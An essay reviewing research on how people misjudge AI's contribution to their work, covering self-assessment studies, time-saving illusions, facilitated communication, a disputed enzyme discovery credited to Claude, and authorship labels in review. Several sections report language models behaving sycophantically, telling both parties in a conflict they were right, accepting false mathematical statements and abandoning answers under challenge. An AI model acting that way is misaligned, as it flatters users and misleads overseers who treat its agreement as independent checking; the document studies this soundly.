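
After the test, participants overestimated their number of correct answers by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences, relative to their true scores. These are modest errors, and the task was difficult. Participants had produced 40 short ideas on unrelated problems in one sitting, with no warning that the source of each idea would matter. The analyst cares more about her report than they did about their ideas, and she may still have the chat log, but her conversation mixed human and AI contributions much more thoroughly than the experiment did.

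People who rely on memory can therefore misreport AI use in good faith. Unlike in the ghostwriter effect, they don't know they are leaving the AI uncredited, so stricter disclosure rules alone would not prevent these errors.

### Mistaking available knowledge for one's own

Forgetting where many separate ideas came from could lead people to misjudge their own ability. Researchers made a similar claim about the internet before chatbots became common. In 2015, Fisher, Goddu and Keil reported that people who searched online for explanations, such as how a zip works, then rated themselves better able to explain unrelated subjects. In 2021, Ward reported that people who used Google in a general-knowledge quiz expected to do better in a later quiz without it. In 2023, Eliseev and Marsh replicated the rise in confidence after online searches.

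Kim, Yu and Yi (2026), in *The LLM Fallacy*, extend the idea to language models. They define the fallacy as treating AI-assisted output as evidence of one's own independent competence. For example, someone might use a chatbot to write fluent Portuguese and conclude that they are good at Portuguese. The authors expect this when three conditions hold:

- the work would normally require expertise
- the output reads like the work of a skilled person
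- the exchange is so smooth that people lose track of who did what.

Kim, Yu and Yi propose that people take fluent text as a sign of skill, and have done too little of the thinking themselves to notice what they don't understand. This hypothesis is plausible, but the paper offers only illustrative patterns from coding and hiring and presents no controlled findings of its own.

The hypothesis makes the testable prediction that working with AI raises people's expectations of how well they would do without it. Many experiments that seem relevant test a different question.

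### Seventeen out of twenty

The best-known experiments on self-assessment with AI are in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024). In the first study, 246 people in the US answered 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. They had to send ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least one message about each problem. On average, they got 13.0 right but estimated 16.5.

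The researchers asked participants how many problems they had solved "using the AI", so participants were estimating a joint result. Someone who thought ChatGPT had done all the work could still have answered "17". The overestimate therefore does not show that participants mistook ChatGPT's ability for their own.

The same questionnaire asked how well ChatGPT would have done on its own, and how well the participants would have done without it.

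| What participants estimated afterwards | Average estimate | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Their score with ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 (their actual score) |
| ChatGPT's score alone | 17.7 | 13.7 (average of 100 runs) |
| Their score without AI | 11.6 | 9.5 (3,543 other people) |

(The estimate of 17.7 is rough, because the answers vary so widely that some must have been above the maximum of 20.)

Participants seem to have overestimated their joint score mainly because they thought ChatGPT was better at these problems than it was. They also expected to do much worse without ChatGPT. Their estimate of their unaided score was about two points too high if they were typical of the general population, but working with ChatGPT didn't raise that estimate, which had also been 11.6 before the session.

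This is weak evidence against the LLM fallacy. Participants may have repeated their earlier answer, or the difficulty of the problems may have made them more modest and hidden an effect of using AI. In the second study by Fernandes and colleagues, 207 people solved the problems unaided and thought they had got 13.6 right on average, when the true average was 9.7. So people who had really worked alone rated their unaided performance higher than the ChatGPT users in the first study rated theirs.

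The second study also raises doubts about whether AI increases overestimation. Both groups expected a bonus for judging their scores accurately. The 245 people with ChatGPT overestimated their score by 3.8 points, and the unaided group overestimated theirs by 3.9. The claim that AI makes self-assessment worse relies largely on the first study, which used a statistical model and found about twice as much bias among ChatGPT users as in the earlier sample of 3,543 people. The second study's comparison is more convincing because its unaided group was recruited for the same study and had the same incentive.

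For an overseer, however, the number of errors left in the work may matter more than the size of the overestimate. In the second study, ChatGPT users made 6.7 errors on average and believed they had made 2.9, or 43% of the true number. Unaided people made 10.3 and believed they had made 6.4, or 62%. People using AI made fewer errors but were aware of a smaller share of them.

ChatGPT users in the first study also had trouble telling which of their answers were wrong. Their average confidence was 82 out of 100 for correct answers and 77 for incorrect ones. A randomly chosen correct answer would have higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 62% of the time, where 50% is chance. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, this is a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.4. The students with the hard factory task could achieve a d′ of 1 from the rectangles alone.

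Fernandes and colleagues report that people with more technical knowledge of AI judged their scores less accurately, but the correlation between technical knowledge and overestimation was only 0.21, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation between people. Two other parts of the same AI-literacy questionnaire, on practical use and critical appraisal, had no significant link with overestimation. Participants rated their own knowledge, so people who generally think highly of themselves may have scored high on both technical knowledge and overestimation. These results are poor evidence that training in AI makes people worse judges of their work.

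Even with ChatGPT, the weakest performers in the first study judged their results least accurately. The lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. Press coverage has nonetheless emphasised that AI removed the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the weakest performers overestimate themselves most. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, writes that low and high performers inflated their scores by similar amounts. The researchers based their conclusion that the effect disappeared on a model that separates a general upward bias from noise in people's self-knowledge. In that model, noise added nothing to the pattern among ChatGPT users.

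### When people have to work without the AI

A better test of the LLM fallacy would have people work with AI, estimate how well they would do without it, and then take an unaided test. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports such data from 704 people who practised fraction arithmetic. Those who had practised with an AI assistant slightly underestimated their unaided test score, whereas the fallacy predicts overestimation. The accuracy of people's estimates did not differ significantly between conditions, including one without AI. Fractions are an easy case for self-assessment, though, because most adults studied them at school and have some idea of how good they are at them. An analyst who has just produced her first statistical model with a chatbot has no earlier experience of modelling from which to judge her ability.

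A school experiment by Bastani and others had a more worrying result. Koch (2026) reports in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* that students did 48% better while practising mathematics with an unrestricted GPT-4 tutor, but scored 17% lower than a control group in a later exam without it. According to Maier and colleagues, the students did not recognise this decline. They failed to notice how little they had learned, though they may not have mistaken the tutor's ability for their own.

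As a general explanation, Koch proposes that AI improves people's output faster than their understanding, and that people judge themselves by the output. This explanation fits the students better than the law-test participants, whose estimates of their unaided scores stayed the same. Koch acknowledges that the direct evidence covers only a narrow range of tasks.

People who overrate themselves may also use too little of the machine's help. In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 46 of the 63 low scorers overestimated their performance on a first batch of tasks. Low scorers then relied less on the AI's advice than high scorers did, which contributed to their poor results. Their weak skills, rather than their overconfidence, could explain some of this. But if overconfidence is part of the cause, an analyst who overrates her ability might be more likely to "correct" sound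 claims in the chatbot's draft than to let faulty ones through.

### Overrating the machine's help

The law-test participants overrated ChatGPT's answers. People can also overestimate how much time and effort a machine saves them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined this in three large preregistered experiments with American adults. The tasks were simple, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling error or summarising a short story, and people could do each unaided in under five minutes.

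In the first experiment, one group said whether they would prefer to use AI for each task, and another group did the tasks with GPT-4o available. The first group chose AI for 33% of tasks, but the second used it for 47%. On the easiest versions, the figures were 20% and 38%. Those who used AI were not significantly faster and reported slightly more mental effort.

People in that experiment chose whether to use AI, so those who found a task hard may have been more likely to ask for help. The second experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning 1,001 people to work with or without AI. A second sample of 600 people, 307 of whom were also in the first, predicted how long the tasks would take and rated, on a seven-point scale, how much mental effort they would need.

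| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |
| Effort alone | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |

People expected AI to save 56 seconds per task, but it saved about 8, which was not statistically significant. On the easiest tasks, people with AI took 10 seconds longer. Writing the prompt took longer on average than waiting for the reply and reading it. On average, people predicted the unaided times quite well and mainly misjudged the time with AI.

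AI did save effort in this second experiment, about 0.6 points on the scale, though people had expected 0.9. The common summary that AI saved neither time nor effort is true only of the first experiment, and the second is the better test. People may reasonably accept a slower method that feels easier. Participants assigned to AI had to send at least one message even if they already knew the answer, which probably made AI look slower than it would be for someone free to ignore it.

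In the third experiment, Yu and colleagues had some people do two tasks with AI and others do them alone, then let both groups choose whether to use AI on later tasks. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of them, compared with 27.7% for the others. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Doing two tasks with AI didn't correct the mistaken belief, although two may be too few to learn from, and habit could explain some of the later use.

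The second experiment compared the average prediction with the average result, not each person's prediction with their own result, so it shows that people in general expect too much, but not that anyone who has just used AI misjudges what it contributed. A 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, addressed this more directly. Experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks in their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. As Yu and colleagues note, the developers took 19% longer with AI. After the trial, they estimated that it had made them about 20% faster.

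The trial measured the slowdown in only 16 developers using tools from early 2025, and that result is now dated. METR's follow-up with newer tools, described in February 2026, pointed towards a speed-up, but METR considered that estimate unreliable, partly because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The finding about self-knowledge may last longer. Professionals who had just done the work, in projects they knew well, were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

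An overseer who makes the same mistake may have less time for checking. Participants in the second experiment by Yu and colleagues expected AI to cut their time by 56%, but it cut their time by 8%. If the council sets the clinic report's deadline on a similar expectation, the analyst will have too little time. She would probably cut the checking short, because it usually comes last.

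## Mistaking one's own input for the machine's independent judgement

The analyst can also credit the chatbot with an idea she supplied. For example, she might tell it early on that she suspects rents, then later mistake its paragraph about rents for independent support. The best-documented case of this error involves two people working without a computer.

### Facilitated communication

In facilitated communication, a helper called a facilitator supports the hand, wrist or arm of a disabled person with little or no speech while that person types. Rosemary Crossley, an Australian educator, developed the method in the 1970s, and Douglas Biklen of Syracuse University brought it to the United States around 1990. People with severe autism seemed to type fluent sentences, though some had never shown any sign of being able to read. Facilitators believed they were only steadying the arm. Some messages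 accused relatives of sexual abuse, so courts needed to know who was writing them.

*An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication* (Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues, 1993) tested 12 people with autism who typed with the help of nine facilitators. The typists had to name pictures of familiar objects. In some trials, the facilitator could not see the picture. In others, the typist and facilitator each saw a picture hidden from the other, and the two pictures were sometimes the same and sometimes different. The typists did not name pictures that only they had seen. When the two pictures differed, any picture named correctly was the facilitator's.

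Defenders of the method replied that the typists were anxious about being tested or had trouble finding words. Either problem might explain a blank or a wrong answer, but not why the typed word named something only the facilitator had seen. A few studies with looser controls reported successes. A systematic review by Hemsley and colleagues (2018) found no new evidence that the disabled people had written the messages, in line with earlier reviews.

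In *Clever Hands*, Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003) produced a milder version of the error in students. Each student rested their fingers on those of a "communicator", who was secretly working for the researchers, above one key for "yes" and another for "no". Only the students heard the questions, but they believed the communicator could hear them too. They had to press whichever key they sensed the communicator's fingers moving towards. The students answered 87% of the easy questions correctly, yet on average they attributed 37% of the influence over the answers to the communicator. Students told to answer at random also got more easy questions right than chance would predict.

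The communicator had no influence on which answers were correct, so the students were wrong to attribute 37% of the influence to the communicator. They still credited themselves with most of it, whereas facilitators credited themselves with none. Facilitators had much stronger reasons to believe the answers came from the person beside them, because they cared about that person. Both results fit Wegner's theory of apparent mental causation, which holds that a conspicuous alternative cause weakens the feeling of having acted.

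### Why sincerity and experience did not help

A sincere facilitator reports what she feels, and she doesn't feel herself choosing the letters. A listener can therefore learn from her report what she experienced, but not who wrote the message.

Experience fails for another reason. In everyday sessions, the facilitator usually knows what a sensible answer would be. How far a message should change her mind depends on how likely it was under each explanation:

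odds after the message = odds before × P(message | typist wrote it) / P(message | facilitator wrote it)

If a sensible message has a probability of 0.9 whoever wrote it, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Even a thousand such messages don't change them, although the facilitator will probably feel more certain after each one. When testers show the two people different pictures, the expected word depends on who is writing, so even a few trials can be decisive. Boynton (2012), a former facilitator, describes in *Facilitated Communication – What Harm It Can Do* how such tests led her to give up a method she had believed in.

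### When a chatbot agrees

A chatbot's answer depends on how the user frames a question, what she said earlier and, in some products, what the system has stored about her. Some of this is desirable. If an analyst pastes in rent figures, the chatbot should use them. If it then agrees with her conclusion, that may support her reasoning, but it is not further evidence that the figures are correct.

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to go along with users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The experiment closest to the picture test is in *ELEPHANT* (2025), by Cheng, Yu and colleagues. They described moral conflicts to 11 models, sometimes from one party's side and sometimes from the other's. In 48% of cases, the models told both the party at fault and the wronged party that they were not in the wrong. A user who saw only the response to her own account could not tell that the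 model would have told the other party the same thing.

Models also go along with factual errors. In *BrokenMath* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev altered mathematical statements to make them false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5, which did best, went along with the false statement 29% of the time. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues challenged three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models gave way in 58% of cases, changing to a correct answer in about 44% of all cases and to an incorrect one in about 15%. Giving way therefore often improves the answer, but once a model has adopted the user's answer, its agreement is no longer an independent judgement of that answer.

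These rates come from models that have since been replaced, and they vary too much between tasks to predict how often a chatbot would echo an analyst's view on clinic staffing. They also describe how the models behave, not what users believe about that behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues come closer to measuring users' beliefs in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2026), where 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants who discussed personal conflicts with a chatbot rated agreeable and less agreeable versions as about equally objective. They seem not to have noticed the extra agreement, although the researchers did not ask them how much their own account had shaped the reply.

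### Co-construction blindness

Ximenes (2026), in *Co-Construction Blindness and Asymmetric Epistemic Vulnerability in Human-LLM Interaction*, uses the term "co-construction blindness" for the failure to recognise that a model's outputs are partly products of the user's own inputs and history rather than independent assessments. Ximenes blames the standard advice to check a chatbot's answers, because it treats users as outside auditors and nobody tells them that they helped to write what they are auditing. Ximenes adds that the consequences grow with the user's authority, since a prominent person's mistake spreads further.

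The analyst is in this position when she reviews a report she helped to make. But the paper offers an argument and two illustrations, with no experiment. In one illustration, the biologist Richard Dawkins talked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for three days and concluded in an essay published in May 2026 that it was conscious. The case shows that a practised sceptic can reach that conclusion, but not how much of what Claude wrote was due to him, because nobody compared it with what Claude would have written to someone else.

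The other illustration is a conversation about Dawkins between Ximenes and a language model. Ximenes told the model that it had been "quite defensive" of Dawkins. The model agreed, and suggested that it deferred to him because he is a respected figure in its training data. Ximenes treats this reply as documentation that models defer to authorities, but by the paper's own reasoning it is weak evidence, because the model may simply have been agreeing with the accusation. Ximenes also proposes a better test, which would attribute identical questions to people of different standing.

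The analyst can check a vacancy rate against official statistics without knowing how language models work, so Ximenes goes too far in also arguing that verifying a model's output requires that knowledge and not knowledge of the subject. The analyst does need to know how the models work when she wants to treat the chatbot's agreement as a reason to skip the check.

### What an echo costs an overseer

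Suppose the analyst has to decide whether each of 100 ambiguous passages in clinic managers' letters blames rents, and half of them do. She is right 80% of the time, so the odds that any one reading is correct are 4 to 1. She then asks the chatbot, which gives the same answer.

Suppose a reader is right 80% of the time, so the odds that her reading is correct are 4 to 1. If the chatbot is also right 80% of the time and judges independently, it agrees with a correct reading 80% of the time and with an incorrect one 20% of the time. Its agreement multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, to 16 to 1, or 94%. If it merely repeats her opinion, it agrees whether she is right or wrong, so the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. If she treats that agreement as independent evidence, she counts her own judgement twice.

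A real chatbot may do some of each. Let e be the proportion of readings on which it echoes her, regardless of whether she is right, and suppose that it judges independently on the rest:

P(agrees | she is right) = e + (1 − e) × 0.8

P(agrees | she is wrong) = e + (1 − e) × 0.2

| How often the chatbot echoes her | Readings it disputes | Her errors among those | Her errors among the rest | Chance she is right when it agrees |
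|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 32 | 16 | 4 | 94% |
| Half the time | 16 | 8 | 12 | 86% |
| Always | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80% |

If the chatbot always echoes her and she takes it for an independent checker, she will expect about six errors in her 100 readings when there are 20. She will also check too little. If her rule is to call the manager whenever she is less than 90% sure, she will never call, even though she should call about every passage because only 80% of her readings are right.

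In this model, the chatbot disputes a reading only when it judges independently, so a dispute always lowers the odds from 4:1 to 1:1, no matter how often the chatbot otherwise echoes her. An overseer who knows that a chatbot is agreeable should therefore discount its support but take its objections seriously.

She can imitate the picture test by giving the letters to a new session without any hint of her opinion, or by telling one session that she suspects rents and another that she doubts it. If the answer follows the stated opinion, it is an echo. Even a neutral session can share her mistakes, for example if the letters are misleading, and its agreement would then be weaker evidence than 16 to 1. Recording her own verdict before she sees the AI's would keep the AI from influencing it.

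### Who found the CRISPR-like enzyme system?

In facilitated communication, the typist seems to have contributed nothing to the content of the messages. An AI system can contribute a great deal, which makes it harder to tell how much people contributed. Biologists disagreed about how much they had in autumn 2026, after Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported a finding made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system, which the company named ART, occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It combines a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knows what ART does.

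Anthropic's team gave Claude a single research brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input and filed 19 reports for people to review (Constantin, 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*). While examining the sequence around one of the enzymes, one agent noticed DNA repeats and noted that it had spotted them "by eye". *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the company's technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, cites the session transcripts as evidence that Claude recognised the repeats from the sequences. It also links this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

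The company did not credit Claude with everything. Its scientists did the laboratory work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that the technical report also describes a second phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude".

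Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years and known about the repeats for more than a year. They had not published this work, but had shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre told the New York Times he was concerned that the information had gone into training later models. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), which draws on Mestre's CNN interview, quotes him calling the two results "essentially the same finding". He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he cannot show that it did. He thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies.

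According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic replied that it knew of no previously published work describing ART, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. The first point is compatible with Mestre's account, since his team's work was unpublished. The other two, if correct, rule out the most obvious ways his chats could have reached the search, but not other kinds of human guidance. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and described such systems as good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field".

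Other critics questioned whether the result counts as a discovery. According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), the biologist Lucas Harrington argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that working out what it does is the real discovery. His argument is about how much the finding is worth, and it could be right even if Claude noticed the repeats unaided.

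Different records bear on the different parts of the dispute:

| Disputed point | Records that could help to settle it |
|---|---|
| Whether the Copenhagen team saw the repeats first | The team's dated drafts, analyses and chats |
| Whether people steered the agents towards ART | The full brief and session transcripts, plus records of any earlier trial searches |
| Whether the team's unpublished work reached Claude | Training-data records and logs of access to the team's chats |

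The session transcripts alone cannot settle the last point. They can show an agent noticing the repeats, but a model may use something it learned in training without mentioning it. Researchers could repeat the search with an equally capable model whose training data ended before the Copenhagen team shared anything, which would be equivalent to showing the two parties different pictures. A simpler test would be to hide artificial repeats in unfamiliar DNA and see whether Claude notices them. Success would show that Claude can find such patterns without having read about them, but not that it did so in September.

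If the Copenhagen work reached the model, Claude's report would not be an independent rediscovery, and the team would deserve more of the credit. The evidence for the repeats would hardly change, because anyone with the sequences can count them. The analyst cannot confirm as directly that rents are keeping nurses away from city clinics, so it matters more to her whether the chatbot's agreement is independent.

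## How believed authorship changes the search for errors

A week after finishing the clinic report, the analyst may misremember some of the chatbot's claims as her own, as participants did in the AI memory gap study. To test whether this mistake makes people miss errors, researchers have to change who people believe wrote a text while keeping the text the same.

### One's own argument in disguise

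Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, did this with arguments that people had written a few minutes earlier. The first of their two experiments, with 237 people in the US, went as follows:

1. Participants solved five short logic problems, choosing one of five answers to each and writing down why it was right.
2. They saw the problems again, each with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer and argument, supposedly from another participant. They could change their mind.
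3. On the fourth problem, the reminder was false. It gave an answer they had not chosen, and the "other participant's" answer and argument were really their own.
4. At the end, the researchers described the switch and asked whether they had noticed it.

Psychologists call the failure to notice such a switch choice blindness. In the first experiment, 47% of participants said they had noticed nothing, and in the second, with 174 people, 54% did. Trouche and colleagues focused on these participants, more than half of whom (56% and 58%) rejected their own argument. Their share of correct answers on that problem rose from 41% to 62% in the first experiment and from 43% to 64% in the second.

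The rise is less impressive than it looks, because the false reminder contained the right answer for anyone who had answered wrongly, and they became correct by keeping it. Most of the people who missed the switch had answered wrongly, so if they had all kept the answer in the reminder, 59% and 57% would have been correct.

Better evidence comes from which arguments participants rejected. They rejected 66% of their own arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones in the first experiment, and 69% and 43% in the second. If arguments for wrong answers count as faulty, these rates correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of 0.6 and 0.7. Participants could therefore tell their bad arguments from their good ones to some extent, and were not just being harsh on strangers.

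The second experiment also recorded how the same people had treated their answers when they knew the answers were their own. They first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change the answer while writing.

| What people were judging | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own answer, while arguing for it | 20% | 24% | −0.1 | +0.8 |
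| The same kind of argument, believed to be a stranger's | 69% | 43% | 0.7 | −0.2 |

People were more willing to reject arguments they thought were a stranger's, and better at picking out the bad ones. The percentages are rough because each is based on fewer than 50 people.

### What else the disguise changed

The false reminder led participants to believe both that a stranger had written the argument and that they themselves had given a different answer. Trouche and colleagues attribute the improvement to disagreement. They think people examine an argument more closely when they reject its conclusion than when they accept it, whoever wrote the argument.

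The disguise also showed people a rival answer. They had five options and no hint when they wrote their arguments, but in the last phase they were comparing two answers, one of which was always right. Accuracy also improved on the problems without a switch, where people compared their real answer with a stranger's. So some of the gain in sensitivity probably comes from seeing an alternative rather than from believed authorship.

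Forgetting that the argument about rents came from the chatbot may change little if the analyst would have believed it from anyone. But if she normally doubts chatbots' explanations, the false memory could remove that doubt.

There is also a selection problem, because people who had answered correctly were more likely to notice the switch. In the first experiment, 64% of them noticed, compared with 41% of those who had answered wrongly. In the second, the figures were 61% and 30%. The analysis therefore over-represents people who got the problem wrong, and perhaps people who understood their own reasoning poorly, who might give up an argument easily whoever they thought had written it.

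If everyone who noticed would otherwise have stood by their own argument, which is an extreme assumption, only about 26% and 30% of all participants would have rejected theirs, instead of 56% and 58%. That is still more than the 14% in the second experiment who changed their answer to this problem while arguing for it. Sensitivity would rise to roughly 0.8 and 0.9, because the people who noticed were more often right. The selection would then exaggerate how strict people are with strangers, but not how well they tell good arguments from bad ones. Other assumptions would give other results, and nobody can observe how the people who noticed would have behaved if they hadn't.

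The criterion for noticing was also generous. In the first experiment, only 32% of those who said they had noticed could say which problem the researchers had altered, so the analysis probably excluded many people the switch had fooled.

Counting the errors people find when they proofread their own text and someone else's would be simpler, but it would not isolate the effect of believed authorship. Authors differ from other readers in more than their beliefs. They know what they meant to write, and may read that instead of what is on the page. They have read the text many times. The mistakes still in it are ones they have already overlooked, or don't know are mistakes. A researcher can remove that last difference by planting the same errors in both texts, but the other two remain.

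Even if people are worse at proofreading their own text, that would not show that falsely believing they wrote a text has the same effect. If the analyst pasted in a chatbot's paragraph and later took it for her own, she never had an intended meaning for the vacancy rate in its second line, and may barely have read it. If she reworded the paragraph, she knows the sentences well but not where the figure came from.

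### A label on a stranger's comment

Researchers can make a cleaner comparison by putting different labels on identical texts. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people in the US to rate how logically accurate 32 comments on news articles were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups, which differed only in what they were told about who had written the comments. In fact, people had written all of the comments with AI assistance.

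| Stated author | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

When a human was named first, participants hardly distinguished fallacious comments from sound ones. The label seems to have reduced their ability to tell the two apart, or the effort they put into it, rather than merely making them more generous. Generosity should also have raised the ratings of sound comments, which had room to rise from 3.8 out of 5 but did not. These participants finished in about 25 minutes instead of 28, and were about as confident as everyone else.

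Readers who saw the "AI" label were no more careful than readers who had no information about the author, and their gap was slightly smaller. Readers detected errors poorly when a human was named as the main author. This is a problem for any policy that relies on AI labels to make readers careful, but it is a good reason not to present a chatbot's text as a person's.

Nahar and colleagues also gave the comments to three language models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The labels did not reliably change how far the models separated sound comments from fallacious ones. The models' gaps ranged from 0.49 to 1.34, smaller than the gap for people who saw no label and at least as large as the gap for people who saw "human".

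The two mixed labels are the most relevant to the clinic report. Both name a human and an AI, but the gap was more than twice as large when the AI was named first. Participants thought comments labeled "human with AI assistance" were a person's ideas that an AI had polished, and those labeled "AI with human assistance" were an AI's ideas that a person had refined. The analyst would naturally describe her report the first way, since people tend to give an AI less credit than a colleague for the same work. But the chatbot proposed the main argument and drafted most of the paragraphs, so the second description fits at least as well. If her director reacts as these participants did, the wording on the cover could affect how many errors the director finds.

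The participants judged strangers' comments, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about people who think they wrote a text themselves. Each participant also saw only one kind of label, whereas a report might mark some passages as the chatbot's and others as the analyst's, and a reader could use the difference to decide where to look. Readers can spot a fallacy from the text alone, but they have to look up a vacancy rate to find out that it is wrong. A few words removed about 70% of the gap between good and bad reasoning. This effect is surprisingly large, and although it held among the 415 participants who could name their label afterwards, it needs replication with other material.

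### Defending a choice one did not make

An overseer may also have to stand by something she approved but didn't write. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, studied this in the kind of rating task used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method companies use to train language models. People pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their picks. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

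Wu had 50 people do 20 such comparisons each. After some choices, they saw the chosen response again and had to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page instead showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice. Only one response was on the screen each time.

Participants objected on 18 of the 200 occasions (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then showed a response that wrongly stated that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

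That example is not typical. Wu sorted all 200 justifications by which response they described:

| Justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that this was not the chosen response | 18 | 9% |
| Describes the response the person really chose | 69 | 34.5% |
| Describes the response on the screen | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

The 42 cases are the only ones in which people clearly gave reasons for a response they had turned down. Wu takes the 69 cases as a sign that people remembered their choice without consciously noticing the switch. They may also have written from memory and barely looked at the page, or noticed something odd and carried on. Nine people who had never objected described the switch in a questionnaire afterwards, which brings the share of participants who showed some awareness of it to 40%. This also helps explain why the detection rate was much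 lower than in the logic experiments, where the researchers described the trick and asked about it directly.

Many of the choices were probably close calls, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Someone with no strong preference between two responses has little reason to defend either one. The study also had no comparison group that saw the same responses without being told they had chosen them, so it can't show that the false heading made anyone worse at finding faults.

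The 91% failure rate makes the result look more important for model training than it is, because the switch came after people had made their choice, and nobody switches responses in ordinary rating work. But the study shows that a written justification is a poor safeguard if software records the wrong choice. Wu describes one such fault, a scoring bug that went unnoticed for months in UltraFeedback, a widely used training dataset. Correcting it changed which response the ratings favoured in nearly half of the examples.

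Wu then deliberately reversed some labels to measure how much damage wrong labels do. In the smaller of two reward models, reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average difference in score between better and worse responses. In the larger one, it took about 33%. But accuracy, the usual test, changed little. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 with 30% reversed. Reversals did much more harm in the pairs that were hardest to tell apart. A rater would also be least likely to notice a mistake in those pairs, though Wu did not test this in people.

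### Labels in code review

Programmers check each other's changes before a project accepts them, and many of those changes are now partly written by AI. In surveys, reviewers say they are stricter with these changes. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, questioned 239 practitioners, of whom 61% said they require more evidence for AI-written changes. If some doubt remained at the end of a review, 44% would block the change if AI had written it, and 19% would if a human had. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a similar survey about changes that had passed automatic tests. For all eight kinds of change, the reviewers who were less willing to accept an AI's version without further explanation outnumbered those who were more willing. The gap was largest (146 against 21) for refactoring, which reorganises code without altering what it does. The study treats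 these differences as upper limits, because the question about AI always came second and was worded differently.

Experiments have mostly not shown this strictness. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 software engineers at Microsoft each review four pieces of code. A sentence in the description said either that AI had assisted with the code or that no AI had been used, and the author appeared as either a junior or a principal engineer. The statement about AI use had no detectable effect on how reviewers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they left. But reviewers rated the same code about 0.15 standard deviations higher when its author appeared as a principal engineer rather than a junior one.

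The effect of seniority shows that a label could sway these reviewers, but not that they would have reacted to AI use if they had noticed it. The author's title was at the top of the page, and reviewers answered a question about the author's level after every review, while the AI label was one sentence in a short message. Butler and colleagues did not ask whether participants had seen the AI label. The optional remarks show that some had, since 28 of 238 mentioned AI when the code had the label, compared with 7 of 236 when it didn't.

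Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, eight in all, but the researchers analysed ratings and comment counts, not how many bugs each reviewer found. A reviewer who finds three bugs can have the same comment count as one who makes three complaints about variable names. Someone could still count the bugs reported in the comments, which would make the study a much better test of error detection.

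The result may not conflict with the experiment on fallacies. The engineers compared a human author with a human author who had used AI, and those two labels hardly differed in the fallacy experiment, with gaps of 0.42 and 0.49. The big difference there was between texts with a human as main author and those with an AI as main author or no author given.

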